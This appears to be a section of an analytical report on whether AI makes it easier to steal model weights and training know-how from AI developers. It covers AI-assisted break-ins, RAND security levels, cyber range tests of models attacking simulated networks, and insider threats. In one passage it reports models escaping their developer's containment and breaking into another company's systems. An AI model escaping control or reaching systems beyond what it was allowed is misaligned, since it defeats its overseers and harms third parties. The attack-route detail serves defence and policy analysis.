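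An AI developer can look for and fix flaws in its own code, but not in the code of a payroll service it uses. Anthropic's account suggests that this difference matters, since its own software held out for days while its suppliers' software failed within hours. But Anthropic is describing its own defences, and one startup's failure to break in over a few days doesn't show that the software would resist a patient attacker.

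Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, said in response to the Anthropic case that connecting outside applications to corporate systems was already an enormous problem for everyone, Crónica Viva reports. Part of the difficulty is the number of connections. In a made-up example, a company that connects 100 outside applications, each of which lets an intruder in once a century on average, can expect about one break-in a year.

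One flaw in a widely used product also exposes many companies at once. Hacktron said that its OpenAI break-in was part of a larger project and that the same route had led to Slack, Meta, Zoom, Shopify and others. 李 cautions that the public details and the companies' confirmations mostly concern OpenAI. If Hacktron is right, the cost of the exploit could be spread over many targets, bringing it well below $3,000 per target.

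RAND's experts estimated that an attacker who tried to compromise the services and equipment used by an average technology company would have a 20 to 40 percent chance of success if they were a lone professional, and 60 to 80 percent if they were a criminal syndicate. OpenAI and Anthropic should be harder targets than average. Two small firms got in within four months, which suggests that the estimate for lone professionals is now too low. These break-ins aren't enough to calculate a new estimate, because nobody has counted the failed attempts. RAND defines success as progress towards the model weights, a standard that Hacktron's break-in arguably meets but Cathedral's may not.

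### The skill that was still needed

No amateur is known to have broken into a leading AI developer with AI's help. Hacktron's staff find security flaws for a living. VPN Central points out that the work in Pedhapati's earlier exercise with Claude was still slow and directed by an expert. The July operation went much faster, but it is not known how often the researchers had to correct the model or how much of the second step they did themselves.

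The step that delayed Hacktron may no longer need an expert, since engineers at Anthropic without security training had already obtained a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. It is less certain that a beginner would have looked at the help forum, noticed that it could lead to staff accounts, and then recognised an agent's connection to the code as the next step. Hacktron's researchers saw the value of each step because they knew how companies connect their systems.

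Cathedral's agents may have supplied some of this judgement too. But Cathedral is a well-funded company that had built software for this purpose, and an amateur would need to get similar software. ARTEX, the attack program behind many of the autumn's intrusions, shows that such software can spread freely. But ARTEX's known successes relied on weaknesses that good security practice would have prevented, while Cathedral apparently got past a developer that was monitoring its own systems.

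A small team of professionals can therefore probably now get a foothold at a leading AI developer in days. It is unclear whether an amateur can, and that may depend more on which tools become public than on what the amateur learns.

### Intruders with something to sell

Hacktron and Cathedral both had good reasons to publicise their success. Hacktron says it builds AI agents that work as autonomous security researchers. In May 2025, more than a year before the OpenAI break-in, it published an essay arguing that AI hackers were dangerous but that the same technology could be used for defence. Breaking into OpenAI with an AI model illustrated both points. Cathedral is seeking federal contracts, and a story about flaws at one of the country's most valuable AI companies is good publicity.

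The targets' responses still support parts of these accounts. OpenAI paid for the flaw and fixed it, and Anthropic confirmed that the agents got in. Claims that the target did not confirm are more doubtful, such as how many hours a break-in took, what it cost and how much of the work AI did. Low figures make a better story, and the company behind each account chose when to start counting.

OpenAI and Anthropic ask businesses to trust them with confidential data, so each has a reason to call an intrusion limited. Anthropic is best placed to know what Cathedral reached, but outsiders can't check its statement that Cathedral couldn't have reached anything more important. Anthropic also had little reason to mention Cathedral's failed attempts except to show that its own software had withstood them.

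The public record rarely includes failed attempts like these. Security companies write about the systems they get into, and few would publish an account of failing to break into an AI developer.

### Insiders, a bugged room and escaped models

Some of the most direct ways to learn an AI developer's secrets have not required a software flaw. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Ding could already open the files as an employee, so a language model would have added little to his access.

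In October 2026 police arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI in San Francisco, Tangermann reports. The accusation is unproven, but planting a device there would have required someone to enter the room, which software skill alone can't do from another country. AI has probably changed RAND's low estimate for physical entry by lone professionals much less than its estimate for software flaws.

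In July 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped its control and, without a human attacker, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, noted afterwards that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models. It warned that other developers could have had such failures without disclosing them, because no rule then in force required them to do so. By late October, according to Tangermann, several leading developers had admitted that their models had escaped and got into other companies' systems.

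### No public report of stolen weights

No public report describes an outsider breaking into a leading AI developer and copying its model weights. Weights have leaked, but through people who were allowed to have them. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had put them online for anyone to download. Mistral, a French developer, shared a version of a model early with a customer, and one of the customer's employees leaked it in January 2024. Both leaks relied on prior access, which technical skill supposedly cannot replace.

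The two AI-assisted break-ins are weak evidence of whether an intruder could have reached the weights. Hacktron's researchers stopped once they had proved they could reach the repository. Anthropic cut off Cathedral's agents, and Cathedral has not claimed to have tried for the weights. A thief would have kept going, and might have failed immediately or got much further.

A successful theft could also stay secret. According to Mandiant's figures, spies often go unnoticed for months, and a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Data breach reporting laws generally cover personal information, which does not include model weights. OpenAI's executives kept quiet about the 2023 intrusion because it had not affected customers or partners, and a theft of weights might not affect them either. A developer would have much stronger reasons to tell the government about stolen weights than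 about stolen messages, but it would also have more to lose by telling the public.

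## What separates a foothold from the model weights

A typical office account at an AI developer gives access to email, chat, shared documents and perhaps some of the company's code, but not the model weights. An intruder who takes over such an account still needs a way to reach the machines that hold the weights, credentials those machines accept, and enough time to copy a very large file before somebody intervenes.

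### Barriers inside the company

The second security level in RAND's 2024 report on model weights includes a rule that weights be kept on servers, never on laptops or other local devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this rule eliminates entire categories of attack. An infected laptop contains no copy of the weights, so the intruder has to get from the laptop to the servers, which the developer can put on a separate network that office machines can't reach directly.

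A developer can't seal off the weights completely because it uses them every day. RAND considered five settings in which the weights need protection: training, research, use inside the company, the public service, and installations on a customer's premises. Most people in these settings don't need the weights themselves. An employee who asks the model questions needs only its answers, though a researcher who studies how the model works may need the weights. RAND recommended keeping copies on a small number of monitored systems, authorising fewer people to read them, and letting staff work with a model without being able to copy it.

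Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, 40 of whom can read the weights (these numbers are invented). An intruder who takes over an account at random has a 2 percent chance of getting a useful one. An intruder who knows the 40 names can do better by targeting those people. Personnel records or workplace messages like those that Cathedral's agents reached at Anthropic might reveal the names.

A developer can also require a second employee to approve any access to the weights. An intruder then has to take over two accounts or deceive the approver. Deception is probably easier where approvals are routine, since someone who approves ten genuine requests a day may not check the next one closely. Skill at deceiving people is therefore still useful after a break-in, especially to an intruder who can read earlier requests and imitate them.

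Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the file is so large. If the weights take up two terabytes, a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry them out in under half an hour. If the developer caps traffic leaving that network at one megabyte per second, the same copy takes about 23 days. The delay helps only if someone catches the thief in that time. The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for 122 days, long enough to copy the file five times at that rate.

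### Phishing-resistant login

A stolen password works for anyone who types it, so many companies also require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. But a fake login page can collect the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that slightly more advanced social engineering can overcome the most common of these schemes.

A physical key works differently because it holds a secret that never leaves it. When an employee logs in, the real site sends a fresh challenge, and the key signs it together with the address of the site the employee is visiting. On a fake page the address is wrong, so the real site rejects the signed response. The employee doesn't have to notice anything suspicious, which matters because training has done little to make people notice.

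Physical security keys have worked very well against phishing. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. A study Google published in 2019 found that codes sent by text message stopped 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks on its users' accounts but only 76 percent of targeted attacks. No user who relied solely on a physical key fell victim.

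In the summer of 2022, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received text messages leading to a fake login page. Three entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't get in without the employees' security keys. At about the same time, a very similar attack on Twilio, which sells communications software, gave intruders access to customer data. The comparison is rough because the two companies probably differed in other ways too, and a company can count only the phishing it discovers. But the way the keys work makes these results believable.

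Employees lose keys, so every company needs a way to replace them. An impostor can exploit that process, as the callers who deceived British retailers' help desks exploited account resets. A company may also leave a weaker login method switched on as a fallback. Other attacks avoid the login. Malware can use a session the employee has already opened, and Hacktron got into staff accounts through a flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system.

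Keys therefore make AI-written phishing emails much less useful to attackers, but they don't have the same effect on phone calls or exploits. The gap in account recovery is easier to close for the employees whose accounts matter most. A developer could require the 40 employees in the example to collect replacement keys in person, which would be impractical for 2,000 people in several countries.

### Promises and outside checks

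Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the protections they intend to apply as their models become more dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to the weights. Its policy at the time aimed to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders, states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups that had state-level resources and could build new attacks from zero-days.

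Anthropic has since revised the policy, but the exclusion of those ten groups shows how quickly an assumption about skill can go out of date. In 2025 it was reasonable to think that very few groups outside governments could find unknown flaws and turn them into attacks. A year later, one of Anthropic's models was writing working exploits overnight for engineers with no security training. The skill that helped define the excluded groups is becoming more common, although state-level resources are still rare.

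Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale and recommended protection between SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model could do. OpenAI uses its own ratings and, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), considers both of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its framework.

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring, according to its *path to astra*. It kept a large training run on hold until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI strengthened the controls to contain its models, but they could also make it harder for a thief to get data out. The incident also shows that a developer may not discover a hole in its isolation until something has gone through it.

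Outsiders can read these frameworks and see whether a developer has weakened its promises. They generally can't check how many people can read the weights, how much data can leave the network, or how often an approver refuses a request. Developers have good reason to keep some of this secret, since the details would help a thief, but they could publish more about results, such as how far hired attackers got and how long the company took to notice. The break-ins by Hacktron and Cathedral were unplanned tests of this kind, but they tested only the outer defences.

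### Three steps to a theft

The barriers after the foothold matter because a thief has to get past all of them. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting a foothold, a 10 percent chance of going from there to an account or machine that can read the weights, and a 10 percent chance of then getting a copy out. The chance of completing the theft is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2 percent.

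| What AI makes four times as likely | Foothold | Reaching the weights | Getting them out | Whole theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| The foothold | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| The foothold and reaching the weights | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.2% |
| All three steps | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 12.8% |

If AI helps only with the foothold, the theft remains unlikely, because even a guaranteed foothold would raise the chance of theft to only 1 percent. If AI makes every step four times as likely to succeed, the theft becomes 64 times as likely.

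Footholds that are easy to get could still matter to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had a 0.2 percent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would have about an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.8 percent each, that chance would be about 55 percent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a developer that catches an intruder on its internal network will look for how they got in and close the route. An attacker also can't easily repeat the later steps without being noticed. The size of the danger therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps after entry.

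### Tests on simulated company networks

Britain's AI Security Institute tests this by giving models a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and a goal inside it. The models have to plan the attack, move from machine to machine and recover from mistakes without human help. In May 2026, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the first solutions to both ranges the institute had at the time. A model solved the harder range that followed, Zero Energy, the first time the institute used it.

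| Range | Model | Attempts solved | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | No active defenders |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated controls, no security team |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Automated controls, no security team |
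| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated controls, no security team |

The two older ranges were small networks with weak defences, and the models started with access to them. An attack on The Last Ones takes 32 steps. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the Institute acknowledged that these ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. These successes therefore showed that models could move through a poorly defended network, but not that they could do so unnoticed.

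Zero Energy was a better test. It represented a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it was the closest of the three to an AI developer. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The designers followed many standard security practices and, unlike in The Last Ones, left no deliberate way through. According to Thesis9, the Institute saw both successful models do "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges.

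GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. RAND's amateur, with $1,000 and several days, could afford five or six runs at the median cost. But the Institute had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict help with hacking. An amateur would have to get past them or wait until a model this capable was available without them.

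A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than the Institute intended. The models had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that the Institute compared them to an attacker who already had a foothold. This makes Zero Energy weaker evidence that AI can break in from outside, and more relevant to what happens after a break-in. The next version will test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

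The range still lacked many of the obstacles between an intruder and real weights. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer mistakes to exploit. Nobody was watching for strange behaviour, so nobody could respond by shutting an account or disconnecting a server. By contrast, Anthropic ended Cathedral's access on the day it was discovered. The results also don't show whether a model could send terabytes past a limit on outgoing data.

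Avoiding detection seems to be a weakness. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100 percent both on challenges that simulated network attacks and on those that involved finding and exploiting flaws, where Sol had scored 94 and 85 percent. On evasion, Astra scored 52 percent, almost the same as Sol's 51. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the Zero Energy results, because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" can describe very different levels of protection.

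A real intruder may not need such advanced skills. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of them used basic methods, including logging in with exposed credentials. An administrator's password left exposed inside a developer's network could save an intruder most of the work that Zero Energy required.

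Defenders can use AI to look for the same mistakes. In a two-week exercise, the AI Security Institute used models to search a test copy of its research platform for configuration errors, and found and fixed several real problems. But Martin also quotes Dave Chismon of the NCSC, who warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent breaks something in the target's network, while a developer's agent could interrupt the company's own training run or public service.

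These tests are a strong reason to raise the chance of reaching the weights in the three-step calculation, but they give little reason to raise the chance of getting the weights out, at least from a developer that watches its network. In the row for this case, the invented numbers give a 3.2 percent chance of theft, four times the chance when AI helps only with the foothold.

### Access that AI has not supplied

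If the digital barriers hold, the attacker needs another kind of access, and there is much less evidence that AI helps with that. The clearest example is access through a trusted insider. North Korean workers have used AI to get and keep jobs, but a new employee rarely has permission to read model weights. Joining the small group that does may take years of good work and colleagues' trust. An attacker can instead bribe or threaten someone already in the group. AI might help choose the person and write the messages, but the employee still has to agree, and anyone approached might tell the security team.

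A model can't supply physical presence or a state's legal powers. Tampering with hardware before delivery also requires more than technical knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that their experts considered it substantially harder for amateurs and lone professionals than attacks through software suppliers, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-running operation.

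The alleged bugging of OpenAI involved two of these kinds of access. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the person arrested on 9 October 2026 was an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Around 30 September, staff had found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. Its contents were encrypted, so the complaint's account of the find doesn't establish what it had recorded.

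The engineer had no permission to enter the room or attend its meetings, but could enter the building as an OpenAI employee. Prosecutors say security cameras showed the engineer near the room on several dates before the discovery. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired the engineer, who is also accused of using AI chatbots to plan the operation. If that is true, AI may have supplied some of the skill, but access to the building came from the job.

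The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The engineer first appeared in federal court on 13 October, and the public record shows no verdict. The Justice Department has not said that the device recorded or transmitted anything useful, or that a foreign government was involved.

### Know-how in chats, documents and code

A recorder in a meeting room could capture an idea but not terabytes of model weights. In their 2026 RAND report on "algorithmic insights", Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define these as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include ways to arrange a model's parts, prepare its training data or have the model answer with less computing. Such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

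Unlike stolen weights, a stolen training method is useful only to someone who can train models or knows a buyer who can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported spending $5.6 million on computing for one model's final training run. That figure excluded earlier research, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. For a rival with such resources, a good method could be worth more than any single model, because it can improve every model the rival trains afterwards. But its value may disappear within weeks if somebody else discovers or publishes it.

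The RAND team identified 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the earlier report on weights. The six additions are former employees, getting information out of people in conversation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. Most of these would be poor ways to steal weights, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers from a screen, but a researcher might explain an important idea at a party.

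Twenty experts rated the attacks and considered several feasible even for amateurs, including social engineering, exposed login details, configuration mistakes, former employees and compromised open-source software. These rely mainly on the defenders' mistakes. The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal too much. Their main workshop took place in May 2025, before models became good at writing exploits, so their ratings for software flaws may now be too low.

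Research know-how is much easier to reach from an ordinary foothold than weights are. It appears in chat messages, design documents, code and meeting recordings that many employees need for their jobs. Limits on outgoing data hardly protect it, because a 50-kilobyte document would pass through the one-megabyte-per-second limit in a twentieth of a second, and an intruder could also photograph it on a screen.

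Suppose half of a developer's office accounts contain at least one valuable idea, and an intruder who gets into such an account can always copy it. A 20 percent chance of a foothold then gives a 10 percent chance of stealing something valuable, and an 80 percent chance gives 40 percent. The one-half figure is also invented, but the example shows that help with first entry alone, which barely threatened the weights, could be enough to steal know-how. The hacker who read OpenAI employees' discussions in 2023 may have needed little more than a foothold.

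AI tools inside the company can make this worse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show employees information they don't have permission to see. An intruder using an employee's account could ask the assistant where to look.

Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the information they need. At the second of their five security levels, staff informally limit sensitive research to the relevant teams. The third level adds formal compartments, monitoring for insider threats and separate networks. The fourth uses encryption to keep compartments apart and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At the fifth, employees can't work remotely on the protected ideas, and suggested measures include on-site living quarters.

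These restrictions would be hard on researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The experts mostly agreed that the restrictions were burdensome but necessary for strong security. They disagreed about when the secrets were valuable enough to justify the burden. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and the second for its know-how. An intruder at such a company could steal the method for training the next model even if they couldn't reach the weights.
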